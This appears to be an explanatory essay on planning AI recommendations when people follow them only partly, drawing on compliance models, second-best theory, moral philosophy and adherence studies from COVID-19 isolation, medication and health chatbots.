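# Designing AI plans that stay safe when humans only partly comply

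## What it means to comply partly with an AI's plan

An AI system that advises people does not control what they do. A driver may take a different road from the one a navigation app suggests, and a doctor may prescribe a lower dose than hospital software recommends. People comply partly when they follow some recommendations and not others, or follow them only some of the time. Medical researchers have studied this for decades, under the name adherence, in patients who take only part of their medicine. Operations researchers, who work on problems like running warehouses and road networks, now study it in people who take advice from algorithms. The practical problem is choosing a plan when the planner already expects partial compliance.

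Suppose a city uses an AI system to coordinate its response to an outbreak of a respiratory infection. Each morning the system advises residents to take a test, stay at home for ten days, or go to a particular clinic, but it can't enforce this advice. It advises one resident to stay at home for ten days, but she goes back to work after four because her employer doesn't pay sick leave. Two colleagues catch the infection from her. The recommendation is ten days at home, the implemented action is four days, and the outcome is two infections. These are easy to confuse. If the city looks only at infection counts, it can't tell whether the advice was bad or people didn't follow it.

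### The basic model

Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, write the planner's problem in one line:

choose r to minimise J(r) = Σₐ P(a | r, x) · ℓ(a, x)

Here r is the recommendation, a is the action the person then takes, and x is the situation, such as the number of current cases and whether the resident has sick pay. The loss ℓ(a, x) measures how bad the result of action a is in situation x. The compliance function P(a | r, x) is the probability that the person does a after receiving recommendation r in situation x. J(r) is the expected loss, the average over everything the person might do.

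Ordinary planning assumes that the human takes the recommended action, so a = r. The compliance function then puts probability 1 on that action, the sum reduces to ℓ(r, x), and the best advice is the best action. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), most algorithmic recommendations come from calculations that make this assumption.

A planner has to know what people do when they don't comply, as well as how often they comply, because what they do instead can change which recommendation is best. Ma and colleagues simulate a driver-assistance system that recommends an acceleration to someone following another car. There are five options, from −1 to +1 metres per second squared, and +0.5 has the lowest loss. In one version, drivers follow any recommendation 45% of the time. Those who ignore +0.5 mostly brake at −1, the worst option, while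 those who ignore a recommendation of 0 mostly accelerate at +1, which is barely worse than 0. The expected loss is therefore 1.023 for recommending +0.5 and 0.916 for recommending 0. The compliance level, usually written θ, is 45% for both recommendations, so the planner could not have chosen between them from θ alone. The driver responses are synthetic, so this is not evidence about real drivers.

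*Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, models a person who first chooses a default action, then switches to the recommended one with some probability. That probability can depend on the recommendation, the default and past experience with the system. The system can also give no advice, in which case the person takes the default action. The model assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through what the person does, and that recommending an action never makes it less likely. Both assumptions seem reasonable for drivers, but I would expect them to fail sometimes in an outbreak. A stay-at-home notice can frighten someone who was staying in anyway, and residents who distrust the city may do the opposite of what it recommends.

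### Why people depart from a plan

For *Intentional and unintentional non-adherence to social distancing measures during COVID-19*, Eraso and Hills (2021) surveyed 681 residents of North London in May 2020 and later interviewed 30 of them about why they broke the distancing rules. They sorted the reasons into unintentional, such as confusion about the rules, and intentional, such as distrust of the government. A planner needs more than these two categories, because a resident who knows better than the AI and a resident who free-rides on her neighbours both act on purpose but call for different responses. It helps to separate five sources of non-compliance.

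Some people are unable to comply. One interviewee's wife was shielding (staying in because she was medically vulnerable), but the family's flat was too small for them to follow the shielding rules. More persuasive advice would not help this household. The planner can either supply the means to comply, such as a hotel room or sick pay, or make a plan that doesn't depend on those people taking that action.

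People who forget a plan or act out of habit are fairly predictable, because they do roughly what they would have done without it. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) build an evacuation planner on this idea in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*. They assume that a resident who ignores the recommended route takes a familiar one, which they model as the fastest path on empty roads. Familiar routes often run through the same few corridors, so residents who take them can cause the jam the plan was meant to prevent. Reminders and simpler instructions are the obvious remedies. But when the recommended route is also the habitual one, everyone appears to comply, and the planner can't distinguish residents who followed the recommendation from those who ignored it.

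People may also disagree with a plan because they know something the AI doesn't, as when the resident knows that the clinic on her phone closed yesterday. In the notation, the planner's x is incomplete, and non-compliance can improve the outcome. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field study of Alibaba's warehouses in which workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm ignored that some items fold or compress. They also describe a retail experiment in which merchants' overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, lowered them on declining ones, and lowered them on average. So before trying to raise compliance, a planner should find out why people override the advice and whether they do better when they do. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri acknowledge that their model can't represent this case, because the person in it has no relevant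 information that the algorithm lacks.

Strategic non-compliance means departing from the plan because, given what others will probably do, people expect that departing benefits them. The North London data contain two opposite forms of it. In the survey, people who saw their neighbours keeping their distance reported more deliberate infringements, about 11% more for each step on a seven-point scale, which looks like free-riding. In the interviews, people said they didn't bother complying because others around them weren't. The survey figure is weak evidence because it is a correlation in a convenience sample, but both reactions are plausible. Either way, the planner can't treat θ as a fixed number, because each person's compliance depends on everyone else's. It has to work out everyone's responses jointly or change the incentives.

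The last source of partial compliance is refusal, a deliberate decision not to follow a recommendation. People with private knowledge or a strategic motive may also refuse, but refusal needs separate treatment when people object to the plan itself or to whoever is behind it, and would still object with better information and incentives. The planner should plan around such a refusal and find out the objection, which may be a good one, rather than send reminders as if the person had forgotten.

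Some statistical evidence supports keeping the sources apart. Eraso and Hills found that trust in the government was associated with fewer deliberate infringements but had no clear association with the total number. Control over whether to leave the house was associated with the total but not clearly with deliberate infringements. The categories overlap, though. Eraso and Hills counted every trip for an unpermitted reason as deliberate, yet people who knew more about the virus and the rules made fewer of those trips, so some people counted as deliberate rule-breakers may not have known the rule. Forgetting is also hard to classify. *Using Theory to Explore the Determinants of Medication Adherence* notes that patients may forget a medicine because taking it isn't a priority for them.

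### Who complies, when, and with which steps

A compliance level of 50% can describe very different situations. Suppose infected residents are advised to isolate for ten days, and one who ignores the advice infects an average of two other people in that time, 1.6 of them in the first five days. If half the infected residents isolate for all ten days and the other half don't isolate at all, each infection leads to one new infection on average. If they all isolate for only the first five days, the average is 0.4. If they all isolate for only the last five days, it is 1.6. Residents isolate for half of the recommended days in all three scenarios, but the outbreak holds steady in the first, shrinks in the second and grows in the third.

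*A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications* (Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues, 2012) set out a medical vocabulary for one person's compliance over time. In *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance*, initiation is the first dose, implementation is how closely the doses match the prescription while treatment lasts, and discontinuation is stopping for good. Persistence is the time between the first dose and the last. The same terms would fit a resident who starts isolating, slips out twice and gives up on day six.

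People can also follow some steps of a plan and skip others, such as taking a test but ignoring the result. This matters most when one step makes sense only if people also follow another, as when a city reopens its schools expecting families to test their children first.

### Markov decision processes

An outbreak plan runs for weeks, and what people do this week changes the situation they face next week. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of each next state. A reward is a loss with the sign flipped. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. A discount factor λ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward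 t weeks away by λᵗ. The return R(π) is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

Take a single school, with invented numbers and λ = 0.9. Precautions are a nuisance, so they always lower this week's reward.

| State this week | Action | Reward | State next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases | Precautions | 16 | Few cases |
| Few cases | No precautions | 20 | Many cases |
| Many cases | Precautions | 5 | Few or many, with equal chance |
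| Many cases | No precautions | 8 | Many cases |

If the head teacher always takes precautions and starts with few cases, the school earns 16 every week, and the return is 16 / (1 − 0.9) = 160. If she starts with many cases, the return v satisfies v = 5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × v), which gives v = 140. Dropping precautions for the first week would lower the return to 20 + 0.9 × 140 = 146 when starting with few cases, and to 8 + 0.9 × 140 = 134 when starting with many. A policy is optimal if no single departure from it raises the return in any state, so always taking precautions is optimal. The baseline policy of never taking precautions returns 92 when starting with few cases.

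Now let the AI recommend precautions every week to a head teacher who complies half the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model the policy that results as a mixture of the recommended policy and the baseline policy:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

If the head teacher decides each week whether to follow the plan, with θ = 0.5, the return starting from few cases is about 113. If she decides once, with the same odds, and sticks to it, the expected return is halfway between 160 and 92, which is 126. Deciding weekly does worse because the school takes four weeks on average to get back to few cases and stays there for only two. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that all-or-nothing compliance always gives an average weighted by θ in this way, and that the plan that is best at full compliance then stays best at any θ. The same average holds across many schools if half of them adopt the plan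 completely, provided the schools don't infect one another, which they do in a real outbreak.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A plan can be considered safe if it does no worse than baseline behaviour on some stated measure. In principle, a planner can always achieve this on average by recommending what people already do, since θ then makes no difference. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet base their guarantee on this, though it requires the planner to know the baseline. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest a related rule, under which a new plan replaces the current one only if a pessimistic estimate of the new plan's value exceeds the current plan's value by a set margin.

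"Safe" can also mean that the result never falls below a set level under any pattern of compliance the planner considers possible. Or it can mean a limit on the probability of a named harm, such as a 5% cap on the chance that the hospital runs out of beds. Guo and colleagues instead add a penalty to their evacuation objective for every traveller who has not reached safety by the end, since a planner that minimises only current travel costs can leave many people on the road. A cap is stricter than a penalty because large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

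A plan can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a hospital has 200 beds, baseline behaviour leads to a peak of 180 patients, and temporary wards could raise capacity to 260. The city is choosing among three plans, and compliance may be high or low.

| Plan | Peak number of patients | Average no worse than baseline (180)? | Never above 260? | Chance of exceeding 200 at most 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
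| A | 100 (90% chance) or 250 (10%) | Yes, 115 | Yes | No, 10% |
| B | 185 for certain | No, 185 | Yes | Yes, 0% |
| C | 120 (98% chance) or 400 (2%) | Yes, about 126 | No, 400 | Yes, 2% |

Plan C is less likely than plan A to overflow the hospital, so a city that cares only about that probability would prefer plan C, even though its overflow would be far worse. How the plans compare with the baseline also depends on whether the city looks at the average outcome or at every case. A compliance-robust plan must do no worse than baseline behaviour under every pattern of compliance, and none of these three plans meets that requirement.

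## Why the plan that is best if everyone complies can be wrong if some do not

Suppose the city in the outbreak example works out the best plan assuming all residents comply, then learns that many of them won't isolate. Keeping the rest of the plan unchanged is sometimes the next best option, but it can also waste effort or do harm, as vaccination against rubella can when too few people take the vaccine.

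### The theorem of the second best

By the 1950s economists had shown that, under strict assumptions, competitive markets lead to an efficient economy, in which no change could help one person without hurting another. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, proved that if something prevents one of the conditions for efficiency from holding, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". A government that can't fix every market therefore may not do best by making the rest as competitive as it can. Lipsey and Lancaster note that the result applies to all maximisation problems, so it covers an outbreak plan as well as an economy.

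The proof, as Wiens (2019) reconstructs it in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, starts with n quantities, x₁ to xₙ. In an outbreak these might be the amounts of isolation, testing, ventilation and so on. F measures how good the result is, and G = 0 is a limit on what is possible. Here G can be total spending minus the budget. The planner's problem is to

maximise F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0

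At the best plan, every measure i satisfies

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0

Fᵢ is the extra benefit from slightly more of measure i, Gᵢ is the extra cost, and λ is the benefit that one more unit of money would bring. Every measure therefore gives the same benefit per unit of money at the margin. If one gave more, the city could gain by moving money into it. Dividing the condition for measure i by the condition for measure n removes λ:

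Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

If a little more testing costs three times as much as a little more ventilation, it must do three times as much good. Now suppose residents won't do enough of measure 1, isolation. Lipsey and Lancaster represent this kind of obstacle as the failure of one condition:

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k ≠ 1

With k = 2, a little more isolation would bring twice as much benefit per unit of money as a little more of measure n, but the planner can't close the gap. It now has to maximise F subject to both the budget and this new constraint, and the conditions become

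Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0

β plays the part that λ played before, and μ measures how much the new constraint matters. Hᵢ is the effect of slightly more of measure i on the difference F₁/Fₙ − k · G₁/Gₙ, which has to stay at zero. Dividing as before gives

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) · [1 + μHᵢ/(βGᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βGₙ)]

The old condition still holds for measure i only if the two expressions in square brackets are equal, and usually they aren't. Hᵢ depends on how measure i changes the marginal value of isolation and of measure n. So the planner can't know how far to depart from the old conditions, or in which direction, without knowing how the measures interact.

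Lipsey and Lancaster conclude that a situation that meets more of the ideal conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer, or even likely to be. They also conclude that when several conditions fail, repairing one of them can raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) gives the example of a small country that makes one good and imports two others. The tariff on the first import is fixed, and the government chooses the tariff on the second. The fixed tariff leads people to buy too much of the home-made good and too little of the first import. If people use the second import together with the home-made good, its tariff should be higher than the fixed one. If they use it together with the first import, the government should subsidise it. If it is a substitute for both, the best tariff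 is between zero and the fixed one.

### A worked example

Two measures are enough to show how this works. Let

W = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − 2c(x − 1)(y − 1)

Here x is how much residents isolate, y is how much the city uses a second measure, and 1 is the ideal amount of each. For any c between −1 and 1, W reaches its highest value, 0, when x and y are both 1.

The number c describes the interaction between the measures. If c is positive, they are substitutes, so a shortage of one makes the other more valuable. Ventilation is probably a substitute, because it protects people from infected residents who go out. If c is negative, the measures are complements, and a shortage of one makes the other less valuable. Testing, for example, prevents few infections if people who test positive don't change their behavior.

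Suppose residents hold x at 0.4 whatever the city does. The city can only choose y, so it looks for the point where a small change in y no longer affects W:

−2(y − 1) − 2c(x − 1) = 0, which gives y = 1 + c(1 − x)

| Interaction | Best y | W at the best y | W if the city keeps y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, c = 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Complements, c = −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| None, c = 0 | 1 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

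Whether the rest of the plan should do more or less depends on the sign of c. The size of the shortfall doesn't determine this, since x is 0.4 in every row. A city that cuts ventilation to 0.7 when it should raise it to 1.3 ends up with W = −0.63, much worse than if it had left y unchanged.

Under the same formula, fixing one failure can make things worse. Suppose testing and isolation are both at 0.4 and are strong complements (c = −0.8), so W is about −0.14. If a campaign raises testing to 1 while isolation stays at 0.4, W falls to −0.36, because the city is now paying for many tests whose results people ignore.

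So far residents have isolated the same amount whatever the city did, but they may respond to the plan. Suppose they always stop isolating too early, at a point where a little more isolation would add a fixed amount to W. If that amount is set so that x = 0.4 when y = 1, their response is x = 0.4 − c(y − 1). If ventilation is a substitute with c = 0.5 and the city raises it to 1.3, residents feel safer and cut isolation to 0.25, and W falls from −0.36 to −0.43. With this response, the best y is 1, whatever the value of c.

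Only this second case matches the theorem. At y = 1, a little more ventilation would still help if isolation stayed the same, so the ideal condition for ventilation is not met, and the city should not try to meet it. Wiens stresses that fixing the amount of one thing is a different constraint from upsetting the balance between two things. When x is fixed at 0.4, the city can still follow the ordinary rule of increasing each remaining measure until more of it is no longer worthwhile, though the resulting amount is different. When residents respond to the plan, that rule gives the wrong amount. A planner therefore has to find out whether a shortfall is fixed or changes with the plan before trying to compensate for it.

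### When the rest of the plan can stay as it was

In the last row of the table, the interaction is zero, so the shortfall in isolation gives no reason to change anything else. Economists call such a problem separable. If two parts of an economy don't affect each other, a failure in one is no reason to depart from the ideal conditions in the other. In *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best*, Davis and Whinston (1962) raised this as a limit on the theorem. Lipsey accepts the limit but knows of few demonstrated cases, if any, and Wiens also treats separability as a very restrictive assumption for an economy with thousands of products.

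Checking for separability should help a city more than an economist, because an outbreak plan has perhaps a dozen measures and the city can test some of the interactions. It could compare the effect of better ventilation in districts where most people isolate and districts where few do. A similar effect in both would be some evidence that the two measures are separable. The earlier result about all-or-nothing compliance across many schools also depends on separability, which is why it fails if the schools infect one another. The weeks within one school are not separable either.

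Often the planner won't know the interactions. Ng (1977), in *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, argues for then keeping the simple rules that are best under full compliance. He assumes that the damage from a wrong setting grows faster the further it is from the best one. If the planner has no idea which way to adjust, a wrong guess therefore does more harm than a right guess does good. In the worked example, suppose x is fixed at 0.4 and c is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. Keeping y = 1 gives −0.36 in both cases. Moving y by 0.3 in either direction gives −0.27 or −0.63 with equal chance, which averages −0.45. Keeping y = 1 also has the best worst case, which matters if the planner has promised a minimum result.

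Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, objects that Ng starts from a world where every ideal rule is already in place and then disturbs it, but real policymakers have never been in that world. If they don't know whether the best setting is above or below the current one, then by Ng's own reasoning they should keep the current one. Moving to the ideal can do harm. In one of Lipsey's calculations, with three equally important goods and a 100% tax on one of them, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on a second good lowers welfare, although a zero tax is the ideal. He also doubts that damage keeps accelerating as a tax rises. Even a huge tax on peanuts can't reduce a whole country's welfare to zero, so the damage must eventually level off.

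In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct but disagree about where Ng's rule applies. Lipsey confines it to cases where the ideal rule is already in force. Ng thinks it has wider uses, and would tax heavy polluters according to the damage they do even without knowing how the tax interacts with the economy's other problems.

A planner's best choice depends heavily on the value its uncertainty is centred on. Suppose the city currently has y at 0.5, and c is again equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The best y is then as likely to be above 1 as below it, and moving to 1 raises the average W from −0.61 to −0.36. So Ng's advice can be right even when the ideal rule isn't in force. But if the city knows only that the best y is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it, it should stay at 0.5. An AI system with a good model of the disease but no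 information about one interaction may be in the first position. One that is replacing a routine nurses have adjusted over many years is probably closer to the second. Neither argument is reliable near a threshold, such as the point where a hospital runs out of beds, because the damage there doesn't grow smoothly.

Planners are also less often completely ignorant than the debate might suggest. A planner that knows the sign of an interaction but not its size can still gain by taking a small step in the right direction, provided people don't respond in a way that cancels it. Lipsey's *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017) calls the theorem a purely negative result. The theorem is a reason not to use ideal rules as a guide to piecemeal changes, but it doesn't mean that anyone has to solve the whole problem before acting.

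Some critics ask why the planner should work around a failure instead of correcting it. Lipsey answers that there are usually too many failures to correct them all, and that correcting only some brings the second-best problem back. The critics still have a point when one shortfall dominates. In the example with x fixed and c = 0.5, raising isolation alone from 0.4 to 0.5 improves W by 0.11, while the best adjustment of ventilation improves it by 0.09. If sick pay would get people to isolate that much more at a reasonable cost, the city should consider it before redesigning everything else.

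### Approximating an ideal

Political philosophers face a similar problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles would be right for a society whose members all comply with them. He set aside most of what he called partial compliance theory, which deals with subjects such as punishment and civil disobedience. He accepted that these problems were more urgent, but thought that people could understand them systematically only through a theory of the ideal.

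The theorem casts doubt on one use of such an ideal, as a target to get as close to as possible. Wiens quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, a one-year-old black Mercedes may be a better choice than a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features. Goodin concedes that the problem arises mainly when people describe an ideal by its surface features. The underlying values, such as comfort and reliability, stay the same, and only the means of achieving them change. This distinction is useful in planning for an outbreak, where "everyone stays at home for ten days" is a surface feature of a good plan and fewer deaths is the value behind it.

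Wiens argues that Goodin concedes too much, because the theorem implies that the right balance between values can also change. He imagines a society whose worth is equality × freedom × security, each measured from 0 to 1, where more of one leaves less room for the others. The ideal has equality and security at about 0.76 and freedom at about 0.67. If equality can't exceed 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and leave freedom where it was, which still follows the ideal rule for balancing freedom against security. But if something prevents the society from following that rule, it should also abandon the ideal rule for balancing freedom against equality, even though it could still follow it.

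Comparing outcomes remains just as important. In the worked example, the city finds y = 1.3 by using W, which ranks every combination of x and y. Knowing that the peak is at x = y = 1 adds nothing to that calculation. The ideal can still help determine what each person owed and who fell short, which seems the best defence of Rawls's approach. A planner that only predicts behaviour cannot distinguish a resident who couldn't isolate from one who didn't bother.

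### Professor Procrastinate

Actualists and possibilists also debate whether people's failures should change what they ought to do. The best-known case comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, because he is the best person for the job. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write a decent review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) has a version about a wedding guest who could be pleasant but would in fact get drunk and ruin the day.

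Actualists think Procrastinate should decline. He is choosing whether to accept, and if he accepts, there will be no review. Accepting would be the first step of an excellent plan, but that would do little for the book's author because Procrastinate would never finish the plan.

Possibilists think Procrastinate should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. Only his own later choices would stop him. Their strongest argument is that actualism lets people escape obligations through their own bad character, an objection that Timmerman and Cohen also discuss. Under actualism, a reliable colleague would have to accept the work, while Procrastinate would be excused because he is lazy.

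Securitists take a middle position, on which a person's obligations depend on what she can bring about by forming an intention now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* describes a woman who would fail to carry out the second step of a plan whatever she intended at the start. Securitists hold that she is not obligated at that time to follow the full plan. On their view, Procrastinate should accept if resolving today to write the review would get him to write it, and otherwise he should decline.

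Much of the disagreement disappears when one person advises and another fails to act. Suppose the editor is certain that Procrastinate won't deliver his review. Even a possibilist can agree that she should ask someone else, because she can't write his review herself. His delay is part of her situation, and planning around it doesn't excuse any failure of her own. The same is true of a city that increases ventilation because residents won't isolate. The possibilist's strongest argument is against people who use their own expected failures as an excuse, so it has little force against the city.

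It is harder to decide what the editor should say if Procrastinate asks her for advice. If she says "accept and write it", he will accept and then not write it. Telling him to decline leads to a better result, but may suggest that he has no duty to do better. She could tell him to accept only if he will start this week, and ask for a first page by Friday before she turns down the other reviewer. An AI adviser can similarly make a later step easier to complete, or hold back the first step until it has evidence that the person will take the second.

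Even then, working around people's failures has drawbacks that a calculation like the one for W can leave out. Someone has to do the extra work, often the people who were already complying, and they can reasonably complain about that even if the total outcome improves. The adviser's prediction may also be wrong. Procrastinate might have changed, but an editor who never invites him again will not find out.

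## How far people follow instructions and advice

The calculations so far used a known compliance level θ. A real planner has to estimate it, and published rates range from about 5% to about 85%, depending on who received the advice, what they were advised to do and how researchers measured the response.

### Self-isolation during COVID-19

The closest real counterpart to the outbreak example is CORSAIR, a series of online surveys about how people in the UK responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Under official guidance, anyone with symptoms was to stay at home, request a test and, if it was positive, give details of their close contacts. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 waves of the surveys, from March 2020 to January 2021. Each wave had about 2,000 respondents from market-research panels, with quotas to match the population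 by age, sex and region. Respondents who had had symptoms in the past week reported what they had done, and the rest reported what they would do if they developed symptoms.

| Answer | Who gave it | All waves with the question | 25–27 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not leave home | People without symptoms | About 70% | 71.0% |
| Had not left home since symptoms began | People with symptoms | 20.2% | 31.3% |
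| Had not left home in the first ten days | People with symptoms | 42.5% | 51.8% |
| Had requested a test | People with symptoms | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The 20% and 52% figures for self-isolation in this table come from different measures, so they don't show a rise from one to the other. The share who had never left home stayed roughly level until October 2020 and then rose. The surveys did not record how soon people went out until late October, when Smith and colleagues could stop counting trips after the tenth day, once isolation was no longer required. On either measure, the January figure is about ten points above the pooled one. The 51.8% figure for January is based on only 83 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 63%.

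Even the ten-day measure is rough. Someone who fell ill on Monday and answered the survey on Wednesday counted as isolating fully, even if she went out on Thursday. Some trips were allowed, though, and 15% of people with symptoms said they had gone out for a medical need other than COVID-19.

These are the corrected figures. According to the BMJ's correction notice, *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (2022), a fault in the ID numbers had hidden which respondents had answered more than once, and another error had put people in the wrong socio-economic grade. Smith and colleagues redid the analysis, and the main findings held.

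In January 2021, the gap between intention and behaviour was about 20 percentage points on the ten-day measure and 40 points on the stricter one. The gap for testing was also 40 points, since 62% said they would request a test and 22% of those with symptoms had done so. The reasons people gave for going out suggest that many broke their own resolutions, although the gap doesn't prove this because the people who stated intentions were not the people who fell ill. The most common reasons were buying groceries or medicine (21.5%) and going to work (15.8%), which a healthy person filling in a survey can easily overlook.

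Intentions can also be a poor guide to whether compliance is rising or falling. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of people in England who intended to self-isolate fell from 81% in spring 2020 to 73% in the summer and 66% in January 2021, while reported isolation rose over the last part of that period. Some of the fall may come from a change of wording in October, from "stay at home" for a number of days to "not leaving the home at all". The rise in reported isolation is also hard to interpret, because isolation became a legal duty in September, which gave people a reason to hide their trips, and the later lockdowns left them with fewer places to go.

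A plan can change depending on whether it uses figures for what people reported doing or for what they intended to do. Davis, Lucas and colleagues (2021), in *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, simulated contact tracing with both kinds of figure from a UK survey. With reported behaviour, 11.9% of people with symptoms came forward for testing and 10.9% of traced contacts isolated. Tracing more contacts, or tracing them faster, then had no visible effect on the outbreak. With intended behaviour, those figures rose to 50% and 65%, and faster and wider tracing helped modestly. Even when tracers reached 80% of contacts, the average number of people each case infected fell by no more than 13%.

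The versions differ so much because the chances at each step multiply. If tracers reach 80% of contacts and tests never miss an infection, the chance that a contact of someone with symptoms isolates because of the tracing is 0.119 × 0.8 × 0.109, or about 1%. If people did what they intended, it would be 26%. A city that planned from intentions might hire more contact tracers, but helping people isolate first would probably work better.

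An average also hides differences between groups. Smith and colleagues found that the odds of never having left home were about half as high for people in key sectors, such as health care and food supply, as for other workers. The odds were higher for women and lower for people in financial hardship. None of these differences passed the study's strict statistical test on the ten-day measure, which had a third as many responses. Such differences matter most when the people who comply least also meet the most people. Suppose half of a city's infected residents are key workers, who would each infect three others, and the rest would each infect one. If 30% of the key workers and 60% of the rest isolate, average compliance is 45%, but isolation prevents only 37.5% of the infections.

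### Taking medicines

The usual figure for adherence to treatment for long-term illness is 50%, from a 2003 World Health Organization report. *Estimating Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence* notes that it applies to developed countries and that rates in developing countries were lower. That paper gives the figure as the average level of adherence, while *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* quotes it as up to 50% of medications not being taken as prescribed. A planner can't tell from either version whether half the patients take all their medication or all the patients take half of it.

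Other pooled estimates are higher. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 328 studies that measured compliance in various ways and put it at 79%. *A cross-sectional study on the assessment of adherence to cardiovascular medications* cites a meta-analysis of 376,162 patients that put compliance with drugs to prevent heart disease and strokes at 57%. The estimates differ partly because studies measure compliance differently. A common measure is the proportion of days covered, the share of days for which a patient had collected enough medicine. It counts patients who collect every prescription as fully compliant, even if they never take the medicine.

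Compliance also changes during treatment. *Estimating Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence* reports that, of 100 elderly patients on several medicines, 55% were not complying at the first follow-up and 70% three months after leaving hospital. A planner that measured θ at the first follow-up and assumed it would stay the same would have overestimated later compliance.

### What the advice asks for

The compliance function P(a | r, x) allows a different response to each recommendation. A planner seems to need this, because people can follow one recommendation far more often than another. In a Swiss study of telephone triage for sick children, *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, 606 families gave feedback. Of those advised to go to the emergency department, 84% went. Of those advised to see a primary care doctor, only 23% did, and more than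 a third of those who did not went to the emergency department instead.

The 84% partly reflects what families wanted to do anyway, since 61% of them would have gone to the emergency department without the call. Among the families who had planned to go there, 52% followed advice not to, which is a better sign of the advice's influence.

The pattern was the reverse on Symptomate, a free website that assesses symptoms and recommends a level of care. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (2026), by Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, who work for or with the company that makes the site, covers 116,890 visits. Among chatbot users who answered a question about what they would do next, 85% of those advised to look after themselves at home intended to do so, compared with 24% of those advised to go to an emergency room and 11.5% of those advised to call an ambulance.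 The figures were lower, at 62%, 10.5% and 5%, for an older questionnaire on the site that uses the same medical reasoning.

The comparison between the chatbot and the questionnaire is weak because users chose which one to use, and only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the question. The ambulance figures may also be missing most of the people who followed that advice, since someone who has just called an ambulance is unlikely to stay and fill in a survey.

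This reliance on stated intentions is common. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on whether people follow health chatbots' advice rests largely on intentions. But intentions can greatly overstate compliance. *Driver response to variable message sign information in London* (Chatterjee, Hounsell and colleagues, 2002) compared drivers' questionnaire answers with what drivers did when an electronic sign warned of a problem ahead. Only about a fifth as many drivers changed route as the answers had predicted, and two-thirds hadn't noticed the message. A questionnaire that prints the message on the page can't measure whether drivers would notice it on the road.

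### Personal advice from AI

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports one of the larger trials of whether people act on a chatbot's advice, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, which had also received suggestions.

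The 75.6% is less impressive given that three in five people in the control group reported following casual suggestions about a hobby. Some of it probably comes from advice to do things people were about to do anyway, or from a wish to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the reported rate only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

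People didn't become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% still reported following advice that was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the study didn't test whether people follow dangerous advice. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, and by the follow-up there was no difference. A planner that measured success by compliance would have counted this as a good result, even though the advice had no lasting benefit.

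Results differ when researchers observe a choice with money at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. Participants rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

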